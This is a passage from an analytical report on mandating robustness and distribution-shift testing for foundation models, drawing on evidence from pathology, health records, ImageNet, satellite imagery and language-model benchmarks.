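BIFOLD describes a classifier that confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital that the classifier associated with healthy tissue. That is one example, but there is broader evidence for the mechanism. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, looked at patches that ten models had misclassified and asked which neighbours had caused the mistake. With five hospitals, a fifth of those neighbours should have come from the patch's own hospital by chance. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did. (Their index was an earlier version, a ratio that can exceed 1, so its values are not comparable with those above.)

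PathoROB also tests how much this can harm performance. Researchers train classifiers on sets in which hospital and diagnosis are at first unrelated, then increasingly correlated, until one predicts the other. Grisi and colleagues ran this test on prostate biopsies from two centres with four models that represent whole slides. In hospitals included in the training data, the models lost between 6.5% and 24.5% of their above-chance performance over the whole range of correlations. Among the 20 patch-level models, those with more biology-dominated representations lost less. This relationship was weaker for new hospitals, which a buyer would most want to know about, with a rank correlation of 0.64 to 0.85, compared with 0.88 to 0.93 for familiar ones.

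These tests create the correlation on purpose, so they show what a classifier can learn from bad training data rather than how often products make such errors. The Cancer Genome Atlas suggests the correlation can easily arise by accident.

#### Can others rely on the index?

Some of the researchers behind the study work for Aignostics, a company that develops its own pathology models. According to BIFOLD, the company used PathoROB to demonstrate state-of-the-art robustness for its latest models, and *Atlas 2* (2026), which introduces those models, reports robustness alongside prediction performance. Aignostics therefore helped design a test on which its own models did well. This is less worrying because the data and code are public, and because Grisi and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands confirmed the main finding. Even for Virchow2, one of the best models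 on Camelyon, biological features did not outweigh hospital-specific ones in 12.9% of patches.

They also found flaws in the index. A patch contributes only if at least one of its nearest neighbours is of the two informative kinds, and on Camelyon just 10–46% of patches did, depending on the model. Each model thus receives a score on a different set of patches. Grisi and colleagues propose a margin that is defined for every patch. If $d_{SO}$ and $d_{OS}$ are the average distances to the five nearest neighbours of each kind, the margin is

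$$\frac{d_{OS} - d_{SO}}{d_{OS} + d_{SO}}$$

The margin runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when biology dominates. The margin and the index rank the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.95 on Camelyon, so the index's flaws hardly affect rankings. They matter more when a regulator sets a pass threshold. A regulator who required an index of at least 0.5 on Camelyon would accept UNI2-h (0.515) and reject Prov-GigaPath (0.375), although their median margins are nearly equal, at 0.04 and 0.01.

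#### How far the remedies helped

The PathoROB study tested two ways to repair models without retraining them: adjusting image colours to a common standard and correcting the representations for differences between hospitals. BIFOLD reports that such methods substantially reduced the risk of hospital-driven errors but did not eliminate it. Ebbert and Della Corte note that even the two together left some loss of performance between centres.

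Later attempts changed the models themselves. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* describes a method that trains a model to represent images of the same spot of tissue similarly when the stain or scanner differs. The average index rose for seven models, from a range of 0.470 to 0.861 before this training to a range of 0.836 to 0.909 after it. However, the researchers used PathoROB scores to choose which version of each model to keep, so part of that gain may come from selection. Tests that played no part in the choice provide better evidence, and they showed that average performance at classifying slides and predicting gene activity improved for all seven models, although the stated probabilities became less reliable for several of them.

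*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) applies a different procedure to ten models. According to the paper on contrastive fine-tuning, *Robustifying* had no method section as of September 2026, so outsiders could not repeat or audit the procedure. A mandate to report only the final index would allow this omission.

#### Results that point the other way

*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance* tests seven AI models on soft-tissue tumours under controlled changes of stain and scanner. Three of them, UNI-v2, Virchow and TITAN, showed encouraging robustness, particularly when the training included a few slides with varied stains. Yet TITAN lost 18.9% of its above-chance performance in the prostate test by Grisi and colleagues. These results are compatible because the soft-tissue experiment changed how the slides looked, while the prostate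 test gave the classifier a misleading shortcut to learn.

Ebbert and Della Corte tested seven models on grading prostate cancer. Accuracy was 71.5% to 79.6% when the training and test patches came from the same slide, and 47.2% to 59.7% when the test patches came from a new slide. Virchow2, which had the best robustness index of the models de Jong and colleagues tested, tied for last place on new slides. HistoEncoder, trained only on prostate tissue, came first, even though the slide of origin was easiest to identify from its representations. The study used nine slides from a single institution, which is too few to rank the models with confidence, but its results show that a good score for robustness to differences between hospitals cannot replace testing the task itself.

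### Health records over time

The comparisons so far are between foundation models, but a hospital also needs to know whether they are better than what it already uses. *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift* (Guo, Steinberg and colleagues, 2023) compares a foundation model with conventional models on electronic health records from Stanford. The foundation model learned to predict the next day's medical codes, such as diagnoses and prescriptions, from a patient's history. The researchers then froze it and trained a simple classifier on its output for each of four predictions: death in hospital, a stay of at least seven days, readmission within 30 days, and transfer to intensive care. The conventional models instead used counts of the codes in each patient's record.

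Guo and colleagues trained these classifiers on patients from 2009–2012 and tested them on patients up to 2021. They measured AUROC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who had the outcome than to one who did not. On tasks where performance clearly declined, AUROC fell after five to nine years by an average of 3% with the foundation model and 7% with the conventional ones. The foundation model also started with a higher AUROC, except for readmission.

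The foundation model's advantage varied a lot by task. For intensive care, AUROC in 2017–2021 fell by 3.3% with the foundation model and 8.0% without it. For readmission, it fell by 7.3% with the foundation model and 4.4% without it. Results were mixed for calibration, which is how well predicted risks match actual frequencies. The study used one data source and one kind of foundation model, with at most 42 million parameters, far fewer than today's language models have. It is early evidence that pretraining can help with changes over time, but it doesn't show that such a model would transfer to another hospital.

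The pathology results are consistent with this, because a model can withstand change better than the older alternative and still be too fragile to trust. It would be sensible for a reporting mandate to also require the score of a simple conventional model, where one exists. Without that comparison, a hospital that reads an accurate report of a foundation model's 3% decline might keep its existing system, which declines by 7%.

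### One model without one list

Guo and colleagues used the same frozen model for all four predictions, and it was more robust than the alternative for some and less robust for another. A single robustness score for the base model could not summarise these results. This is the main obstacle to a mandate that applies at a foundation model's release, because a model with no single intended use has no single list of shifts to test.

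Testing every use would be expensive. One benchmark for the fine-tuned pathology models contains 38 classification tasks. With five shifts per task and 200 labelled cases per shift, a developer would need 38,000 labelled cases, or somewhat fewer if tasks could share them. The benchmark also includes only tasks that researchers have already thought of.

Merging the lists would not solve the problem, because tasks differ in what a model should ignore. A tumour detector should give the same answer whether a stain is pale or dark, but a tool that checks the quality of a laboratory's staining must detect that difference. A base model that had lost all information about staining would therefore suit the tumour detector but make the quality tool useless. Colour correction carries a similar risk even in diagnosis, since it may suppress colour information that is relevant to the disease.

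Xian and colleagues propose specifying robustness tests by task, which is a good approach for finished products. The seller of a pharmacy chatbot knows that customers will misspell drug names and ask for medicines that need a prescription. A regulator could reasonably refuse the product until the seller had tested for both. In *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation*, Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026) simulate changes in the standard tissue stain toward known, measurable targets, so a specification could state exactly how much staining variation a product must withstand.

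It is much less clear whether a task specification can bind the developer of the base model. Both of Xian and colleagues' examples are products. If the duty depends on the intended use, the developer of a base model can declare no intended use, or release the model for research only, as the developers of UNI did. Nothing suggests they chose this licence to avoid testing, but a mandate would give other developers a reason to do so.

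The whole duty would then fall on the company that builds the product, which may be unable to fix the problems it finds. In Xian and colleagues' table of possible fixes, only the model provider changes the weights or the architecture, at high cost. The user can improve the prompts and adjust how far to trust the output. If a copilot fails on one vendor's scanners because the base model was trained on few images from them, better prompts probably won't help. This is less of a problem when the weights are published, because any company with suitable slides could then try the contrastive method, which trains additional parameters amounting to less than 5% of the original model. A company that can only send requests to the developer's servers usually can't do this.

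The base developer could still have a narrower duty, in line with the Ada Lovelace Institute's view that rules for the foundation model should cover the risks common to many uses. PathoROB requires tissue labels and hospital names but no finished product, and its results are informative because nearly every diagnostic use of a slide should be unaffected by which hospital the slide came from. BIFOLD notes that the developers of GenBio-PathFM already report their PathoROB scores alongside accuracy, so testing a base model for this is evidently practical. The duty would cover only shifts that someone had thought to label, and Grisi and colleagues concede that their own measure cannot detect unlabelled ones.

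This approach works for pathology models because their developers know which field the models will be used in, even if they don't know the exact task. A pharmacy chatbot, however, may use a general-purpose language model that its developer didn't release for any particular medical field. The chatbot's maker could ask that developer for test results as a condition of buying access, but a small company has little power to insist.

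## Image models: whether out-of-distribution scores add to ordinary accuracy

Requiring out-of-distribution tests of a general-purpose model is worthwhile only if they add information beyond the accuracy score that developers already publish. Much of the evidence on this comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs on which researchers have compared hundreds of models. In the standard test, a model assigns each photograph to one of 1,000 classes.

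### The ImageNet experiments

Recht and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a second test set, ImageNetV2, by closely following the original collection process. Developers had spent years choosing models by their scores on the first set, so the leading models might have been good at those photographs and little else. Accuracy fell by roughly 11–14% on the new set. But the ranking hardly changed, because the new scores lay almost exactly on a line when plotted against the old ones, as Miller, Taori and colleagues recount in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021).

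ImageNetV2 differs only slightly from the original ImageNet test set. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori et al., 2020) compared about two hundred models under a wider range of changes. It separated natural shifts, where the test photographs are real and unaltered, from artificial ones, where someone adds noise, blur or other defects to existing photographs. The linear relationship between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under shift also appeared on natural shifts such as the unusual viewpoints in ObjectNet.

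Miller and colleagues then looked for the pattern outside ImageNet, using more than 3,000 models. For each pair of datasets, they trained models on the first, tested them on new examples from both, and plotted one score against the other. They rescaled both axes with the probit function, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%, because the points then fit a straight line better.

| Training data | Out-of-distribution test | $R^2$ | Models |
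|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| CIFAR-10, small photographs in ten classes | CIFAR-10.2, a new set built in a similar way | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| Satellite images from 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, scored on the worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife photographs from automatic cameras | Cameras in new places, models pretrained on ImageNet | 0.881 | 66 |
| The same wildlife photographs | The same new cameras, models without pretraining | 0.536 | 63 |

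$R^2$ is the share of the variation in out-of-distribution scores that the line accounts for. If those scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, an $R^2$ of 0.996 would mean that the line's predictions were typically off by only about 0.6 points. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data only moved it along the line. Even much older methods, such as classifying a picture by its nearest neighbours, followed the same line as modern networks.

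### Effective robustness

A model may do well on a new test set simply because it is better at recognising images in general. Effective robustness removes this advantage by subtracting the score that one would expect from the model's in-distribution accuracy:

$$\text{effective robustness}(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f)\big)$$

Here $\beta$ is a baseline curve that researchers fit to other models, usually ones trained only on the in-distribution data. Suppose a model scores 76% in-distribution, and the curve predicts that it will score 65% on the new set. If it scores 70%, its effective robustness is 5 percentage points.

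Now suppose the curve is a straight line with a slope of 1 on the probit scale, and a second model scores 86% in-distribution. The curve predicts a score of about 78% on the new set. If the model scores 75%, its effective robustness is about −3 points, even though it classifies more of those photographs correctly than the first model does. Someone who has to classify such photographs should choose the second model. Effective robustness helps researchers learn which training methods make models more robust, but a report that gave it without the raw accuracy would mislead buyers.

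The measure also requires a lot of test data. With only 200 images, the margin of error on the 70% would be 6.4 points, so the gain of 5 could be due to chance. The prediction has its own error, and it depends on which models went into the baseline, so two developers with different baselines could report different effective robustness for the same model.

### Is the second score redundant?

These results suggest an objection to a mandate. If ImageNet accuracy predicts ImageNetV2 accuracy to within a point, a regulator who makes every developer report both learns almost nothing new from the second. A developer can also raise its out-of-distribution score just by improving ordinary accuracy.

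The relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores that earlier work found for conventional models seems to extend to at least one kind of foundation model. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested nine models that make predictions from tables of data, on three datasets with real shifts. All nine lost accuracy, and their scores followed the same relationship. Models pretrained on real tables did better under shift than models pretrained on synthetic ones, mainly because they were already more accurate on in-distribution data.

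However, someone has to measure the line for each shift before anyone can use it, because its position varies. Models lose far more accuracy on ObjectNet than on ImageNetV2, for example, and an ImageNet score alone would not reveal either loss. This favours having a public body test a range of models once for each shift and publish the line. Developers of ordinary models could then skip the test, so the objection counts only against requiring every developer to test.

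Some shifts also have no usable line. Miller and colleagues' clearest example is Camelyon17, the WILDS test with tissue slides from a new hospital. Among models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95%. The spread remained after they averaged each model over ten training runs. The linear fit was also poor when they added random noise to CIFAR-10 images. $R^2$ was only 0.44, but it rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same statistical structure as the images. Their mathematical model accounts for this difference, but nobody can yet predict whether an arbitrary new shift will follow a line.

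#### Foundation models that leave the line

Ordinary accuracy may be least informative for the models that a mandate would cover. In *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models*, Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022) collected results for more than two hundred image classifiers. They used the share of ImageNet accuracy that a model keeps under a shift, rather than effective robustness.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Share kept, natural shifts | Share kept, artificial shifts |
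|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-L2-NS | 88.3% | 81% | 82% |
| ViT-L-16-384 | 85.2% | 66% | 71% |
| CLIP-ViT-L-14 | 75.5% | 94% | 68% |
| ResNet-34 | 73.3% | 42% | 47% |

CLIP and ResNet-34 are only 2 points apart on ImageNet, but their shares imply accuracies of roughly 71% and 31% on natural shifts. A buyer who saw only the ImageNet scores would think the two models were nearly equal, so for this pair the out-of-distribution score adds a lot of information.

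Only three models, CLIP, ALIGN and BASIC, kept at least 90% of their accuracy on natural shifts. All three had learned to match pictures with text from at least 400 million examples. None of the models that Feuer and colleagues could test kept 90% under artificial shifts, and they knew of no results that the developers of the large private models had published on the two main artificial test sets. Those developers may never have run the tests, but readers of their papers would have seen results only for the kind of shift on which such models do well.

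Robustness also depends on how someone adapts a foundation model. Miller and colleagues took models pretrained on ImageNet and used them on CIFAR-10 with and without further training on CIFAR-10. With it, the models returned to the ordinary line. Without it, they left the line and lost less accuracy on the new test set, but they still lost some, which suggests that the new pictures are partly harder. Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, found a comparable effect in text. The best model with full additional training was more than 10 points ahead of the best model that only saw examples in its prompt on the original dataset, but the two did about equally well on the other datasets. A developer's robustness score for a base model may therefore no longer apply once a customer has trained the model further.

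### Tests that leave out the harmful shift

The objection also assumes that existing tests contain the shifts that cause trouble. Researchers at Stanford University dispute this. *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, explains their argument with a 2019 study of a model for detecting pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, on X-rays. Many patients with the condition in the dataset had a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment after the diagnosis. The model learned to detect the tube, so it could miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

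The tube is a spurious correlation, or shortcut, because it appears with the diagnosis in the training data but isn't a sign of the disease. If patients at a second hospital also get their X-rays after treatment, the shortcut works there too. A model that relies on it more will score higher at both hospitals, the scores will fall on a line, and the model will seem robust on the test.

A hypothetical example shows how much a test has to change the shortcut before it exposes the problem. The lung gives a reading that averages +1 in patients with a collapsed lung and −1 in others, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. The tube gives a second, independent reading that is equally informative in training. One model uses only the lung reading, and the other adds the two together. If the tube reading averages $+s$ and $-s$ in the two groups at the new hospital, with the same noise,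 the second model's accuracy there is $\Phi\big((1+s)/\sqrt{2}\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Strength of the tube reading in the test | Model using lung and tube | Model using lung only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in training) | 92% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 86% | 84% |
| 0 (tube uninformative) | 76% | 84% |
| −1 (relationship reversed) | 50% | 84% |

In the second row, the shortcut is only half as strong as in training, but the model that uses it still scores higher. It scores lower only if the shortcut's strength falls below about 0.41. A benchmark with a milder shift than that would rank the models in the wrong order for a ward of untreated patients.

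*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* generalises this condition to say that a test is reliable if the shortcut's link to the correct answer is reversed or sufficiently weakened out of distribution. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, call a benchmark without such a shift misspecified, and show that a well-specified one should not produce a strong positive line. In an extreme case simulated in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), shape determines the right answer, while colour agrees with it 98% of the time in training and 2% of the time in the test. A classifier trained in the ordinary way reached nearly 99% accuracy on the training data and 14% on the test, while one that used only shape stayed near 85% on both.

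The Stanford researchers then examined datasets from WILDS and from DomainBed, another widely used collection, and found that many of them showed the line. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) had introduced DomainBed to compare methods designed to cope with new kinds of data, and found that careful ordinary training did as well as the specialised methods. The Stanford finding could explain this result, because a method that removes shortcuts offers no advantage if the datasets contain no harmful change in a shortcut.

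#### How far the reply goes

A misspecified benchmark is still informative for some uses. A museum that wants to sort photographs much like ImageNet's can learn what it needs from a model's ImageNetV2 score, whether or not scores on that benchmark track ordinary accuracy. The score is misleading when a developer presents it as evidence that the model doesn't rely on shortcuts.

Stanford HAI reports that the researchers advise preferring benchmarks where ordinary and out-of-distribution accuracy don't fall on a line. That is a useful filter, but the absence of a line doesn't prove that a benchmark tests for shortcuts. Random noise broke the line on CIFAR-10 with no shortcut involved. On Camelyon17, part of the scatter may come from the similarity of images from the same slide or hospital. A regulator would still need someone to name the shortcut and show that its link to the answer changes.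 The later conference version of *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* recommends looking for datasets from natural interventions such as a pandemic.

A good average score on a test set may also conceal harmful shortcuts. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard test sets for groups of examples on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse, and these groups sometimes made up more than half of the set. An article from MIT's department of electrical engineering and computer science, *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, reports that chest X-ray models that improved overall did worse on patients with pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs. A search designed to find bad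 groups will tend to find some, but doctors would recognise the pleural patients as a group, and a report could name that group in advance.

A well-specified test can also stop being well specified when the training data changes. *ColoredMNIST*, a set of handwritten digits in which colour is the shortcut, includes a test where the usual relationship between colour and digit is reversed. In *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022), ordinary methods did badly on this test, but much less badly once the training data included another set with the relationship reversed. Training on such examples is an improvement if it removes reliance on the shortcut everywhere, but it may reduce accuracy elsewhere. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports that training two vision-language models on examples with misleading cues raised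 their accuracy on new kinds of misleading cue and lowered it on ordinary examples. A mandate should therefore require both out-of-distribution and ordinary accuracy scores.

### Satellite images under cloud and noise

The table above contains a satellite test in which models followed the line closely. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) reached a less reassuring result with 16 encoders. Like the pathology models, these turn images into representations. Some had learned from satellite and aerial images, others from ordinary photographs, and one was a simple untrained baseline. The researchers froze each encoder and trained a small classifier on top, for four classification datasets and five in which the model labels every pixel. They then added three artificial defects (cloud and shadow, sensor noise, and blur from the satellite's motion) to the test images at five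 levels of severity. They left cloud out of the pixel-labelling tests, partly because models already have to label cloud in one of those datasets.

Every encoder got worse as the defects became more severe. The following averages are for the classification datasets, where clean accuracy was 84%.

| Defect | Accuracy at severity 3 | Accuracy at severity 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 66% | 47% |
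| Cloud and shadow | 34% | 15% |
| Sensor noise | 15% | 8% |

The encoders' accuracy ranking also changed. Kendall's τ compares two rankings by subtracting the share of pairs in the opposite order from the share in the same order. Between clean images and images with cloud at severity 3, τ was 0.39, so about 83 of the 120 pairs among the 16 encoders kept their order and 37 swapped. For sensor noise at the same severity, τ was 0.05, close to the 0 expected from a random ordering.

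This is consistent with the $R^2$ of 0.984 in the earlier satellite test. Miller and colleagues compared weak models with strong ones, and a large gap usually remains when the images change. Many of the 16 encoders start close together, so a small difference in how much cloud affects them is enough to change their ranking. The comparison among these encoders is more relevant to a buyer, who usually chooses among the leading models. However, with only 16 encoders, the interval around each τ is wide. Lehmann and colleagues put more weight on the decline in τ as severity increased, which appeared for all three defects.

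The most useful new information was about calibration error, the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. On clean images, encoders pretrained on satellite images and those pretrained on ordinary photographs were practically the same, with accuracy of 84.7% and 83.9% and calibration errors of 0.034 and 0.038, respectively. Under cloud at severity 3, the error was 0.40 with satellite pretraining and 0.24 with ordinary photographs, almost always because models were too confident. The benefit of setting aside the least confident 10% of results also shrank towards zero as the image defects grew, which matters to an agency that might plan to have a person check those results. The agency could not have foreseen this from accuracy or calibration on clean images. None of the 152 papers on geospatial foundation models that the researchers audited reported a calibration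 measure.

The defects are artificial, and the highest levels are extreme. At severity 5, some cloud covers the entire image, so low accuracy is unsurprising. The encoders were also frozen, and further training of the whole model might change the results. For real shifts, Lehmann and colleagues cite EarthShift, a benchmark with new regions, sensors and periods. Eight geospatial models lost roughly 15–20% on it, and satellite pretraining gave no advantage. That loss is much smaller than under heavy cloud, but large enough to matter to a user.

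A single robustness score would hide most of this. On four of five datasets in *RSPDBench* (2026), another test of Earth-observation models, ranking models by how much performance they lost from reduced resolution gave nearly the reverse of ranking them by how much they lost from an error in the sensor's gain. The model that coped best with blur was the most sensitive to sensor calibration errors on all four satellite datasets. Rankings were more stable in *Benchmarking Geospatial Foundation Models under Calibrated Label Errors* (2026), which put mistakes into labels instead of changing images. The clean ranking of nine encoders largely predicted their ranking after the mistakes were added, with an average rank correlation of 0.91. Models that combine images and language may behave more like those in *RSPDBench*. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a benchmark with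 14 kinds of image corruption on which accuracy and robustness were only weakly correlated.

### What counts as new to a web-scale model

For a model trained only on ImageNet photographs, a sketch of a dog is out-of-distribution. CLIP was trained on hundreds of millions of pictures from the web, which probably included many sketches, as well as blurred and badly compressed photographs. A high score on a sketch test therefore doesn't show whether CLIP learned what dogs look like in any medium or just had plenty of practice with sketches. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that a model can look robust because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data and still fail when the goal or some hidden assumption changes.

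A buyer who needs to classify sketches can ignore the difference. It matters when someone uses the score to predict how a model will handle an untested change, such as a new type of medical scanner, because training on sketches would be very weak evidence of that.

Researchers noticed the problem early but mostly worked around it. When Miller and colleagues tested pretrained models, they still called the task's own training data "in-distribution", but acknowledged that the extra data changed the meaning of the term. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the standard definition requires an unseen test domain but doesn't address pretrained weights, which may already contain information about that domain. This problem is broader than the memorisation of test questions in language models, because pretraining data can include the same kind of image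 as the test set without including any of the test images.

*Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes defining "out-of-distribution" separately for each stage of training. An input is out-of-distribution for a stage if it is unlikely under that stage's data, and out-of-distribution for the foundation model if this is true of any stage that matters for the task. For example, X-rays from portable scanners might be common in the pretraining data but absent from the labelled examples that a company used to build its product. A report could then state which stage lacked them, which would help identify who can fix the problem.

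Applying the definition requires knowing the data used at each stage. Wang and colleagues call a distribution fully observable if a representative sample is available, partially observable if only summary statistics or an unrepresentative part of the data are available, and unobservable if there is no sample. They write that pretraining data are often partially observable or unobservable, especially for proprietary models. In those cases, an outsider can't establish that a test set is out-of-distribution. Effective robustness is also hard to interpret, because its baseline comes from models with known training data, and a high value may only mean that the newer model was trained on more data.

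One response is to use harder tests, such as LAION-C, a newer image benchmark whose distortions are meant to be unfamiliar even to models trained on web-scale data. This works until developers add the same distortions to their training data, and if the data are secret, nobody outside will know when that happens. Odd distortions are also less like the changes that users meet in practice. Another approach is to train a model from scratch on data the researchers control. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trains a small language model on stories that should contain no typing errors, so that typing errors are certain to be new to it. This gives a clean experiment, but it can't establish what is new to a model that someone else has already trained.

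The developer is in a much better position because it could search its training data for images close to those in the test, or for the type of change being tested, and publish the result beside each score. A rule might require this, and require the developer to give an auditor a representative sample if it won't publish one for commercial or legal reasons. This would probably cost less than collecting new labelled images.

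Wang and colleagues would go further and test whole systems, including their ability to look things up, decline to answer or pass a case to a person, because, they argue, nobody can list every shift in open-ended use in advance. That is a reason to doubt claims of general robustness, but it is no objection to a report on one named shift, for example on whether a model still finds collapsed lungs in patients without chest tubes.

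Outsiders can run that particular test without seeing the training data, by comparing treated and untreated patients. But someone first has to suspect that the tube matters, which is much easier for people who can see how often tubes appear in the training images.

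## Language models: which shifts to test and how far the scores can be trusted

A hospital can test a chest X-ray model on its own patients and compare the score with the one from the hospital that built the model. Such a comparison is rarely possible for language models, because their training data are vast and often undisclosed, and most users prompt the model without training it for a task. Researchers therefore usually alter questions from an existing benchmark and check whether the model still answers correctly. This requires no access to the training data, and each original question serves as a control for its altered version.

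### One question and its alterations

The question below is invented. Its answer options are 600, 900, 1,200 and 1,800 mg.

| Alteration | What the model receives | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| None (original) | A patient weighs 60 kg and needs 15 mg of paracetamol per kg. How large is the dose? | 900 mg |
| Rewording | At 15 mg of paracetamol per kg, what dose should someone who weighs 60 kg receive? | 900 mg |
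| Typing errors | A pateint weighs 60 kg and neds 15 mg of paracetamol per kg. How large is the dsoe? | 900 mg |
| Changed number | A patient weighs 40 kg and needs 15 mg of paracetamol per kg. How large is the dose? | 600 mg |
| Replaced option | The original question, with "None of the other answers" in place of "900 mg" | None of the other answers |
| Another language | Un patient pèse 60 kg et a besoin de 15 mg de paracétamol par kg. Quelle est la dose ? | 900 mg |
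| Longer task | Find the patient's weight in a 40-page record, check for liver disease, calculate the dose and write the prescription | A correct prescription |

A model that has memorised the original may still answer "900 mg" for the patient who weighs 40 kg, so changing the numbers helps to separate calculation from recall. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) changed the names and numbers in school mathematics questions, and the models of the time became less accurate. Those models are now out of date, so the result is only of historical interest.

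Longer tasks are harder partly because errors accumulate. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot correct its mistakes, it will complete a 100-step task only 37% of the time.

A test in another language also needs a control. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports that four models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on 793 questions from Japan's medical licensing exam. These scores are excellent, but without results on the same questions in English, they don't show whether the models did worse in Japanese. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* (Gündoğdu Öğütlü, Solomon and Çelik, 2026) included such a control by giving five newer models 50 published and 50 newly written questions, each in English and Turkish. Because the questions are the same in both languages, the language comparison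 is fairly precise. The comparison between published and new questions is less precise because it uses different questions. If a model's true accuracy were 90% on both sets, its two scores could still differ by 12 points by chance. To compare the two sets, researchers therefore have to combine results from several models or write more questions.

### HELM's early robustness scores

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), by Liang, Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford University (2022), is the best-known early attempt to report robustness beside accuracy for every model. It tested 30 models from 12 organisations, using 16 core scenarios, such as answering questions about a story or detecting toxic comments, and seven kinds of measure, including robustness. Before HELM, the average model had results on only 17.9% of the core scenarios, and several models had no public results. HELM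 raised the average to 96.0% and tested every model under the same conditions.

For robustness, HELM mostly used mild changes such as misspellings and altered capital letters, and took the model's worst result across the versions of each question. If $Y_{ij}$ is 1 when the model answers version $j$ of question $i$ correctly and 0 when it doesn't, the score over $n$ questions is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_j Y_{ij}$$

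Suppose a model answers 95% of questions correctly in each of five versions of a test, and a question counts as correct only if the model gets it right in all five. The model scores 95% if it fails the same questions every time, but 75% if it fails different ones each time. Adding a sixth version can only lower the score or leave it unchanged, so a rule that required this measure would have to specify the number of versions.

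More accurate models were generally also more robust, but there were large exceptions. TNLG v2, a model from Microsoft and Nvidia, was the third most accurate on questions about stories, with 72.6%, but its score fell to 38.9% when the questions contained these small changes.

Liang and colleagues deliberately left out distribution shift in the fuller sense. They explained that it requires labels for the groups or sources in the test data and information about what each model was trained on, which they didn't have. HELM therefore shows how models cope with untidy versions of familiar questions, which is much narrower than how they cope with a new population. It did include a comparison of dialects, in which one model, OPT, needed 40% more bits per byte to predict tweets in African American English than in White English. (Fewer bits mean better predictions.)

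A year later, HELM's successor, *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023), dropped the altered questions to make the benchmark lighter, and because the robustness scores, "at least the simple ones" in the original, had correlated well with accuracy. The ImageNet results support the same argument that robustness scores are redundant, and the argument has the same weakness here. Robustness and accuracy can correlate strongly across 30 models of very different quality even when one model's score drops 34 points, and that drop would matter to anyone who had bought the model.

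### Typing errors and rewordings in newer models

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, repeated the exercise with more recent models. They altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks in four ways: they made word-level changes such as typing errors, missing small words and wrongly split words; put spaces, quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt; added context such as emotional phrases and invented personas; and had GPT-4o reword the questions. A language model checked samples for changes in meaning, and three experts labelled the riskiest kinds of change. Of the cases judged, 99.8% kept all the information needed to answer.

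The table shows results for five of the eight models. Each figure is the drop, in percentage points, under the worst alteration in its group, averaged over the six benchmarks.

| Model | Word-level changes | Padding | Added context | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
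| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Padding hurt the large models much less than the smallest Llama, but word-level changes hurt all of them by similar amounts. The word-level losses matter for the pharmacy chatbot, because its customers will misspell the names of medicines. The figures probably overstate the typical loss, because they use the lowest of several scores, which is partly a matter of chance. GPT-5 also ran in a mode with very little reasoning, which Romanou and colleagues treat as a lower bound on its performance. For Claude Opus 4.5, they separately measured the effect of three damaging word-level changes with and without written-out reasoning. Reasoning raised overall accuracy but reduced the loss from these changes only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

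An average can also hide how erratic a model is. Suppose two models each answer 80% of all versions correctly. One always gets eight questions out of ten right and always fails the other two. The other answers every question correctly in eight of ten versions. A user of the second model cannot know which wording will fail. Romanou and colleagues separate the two cases by splitting the variance in right and wrong answers:

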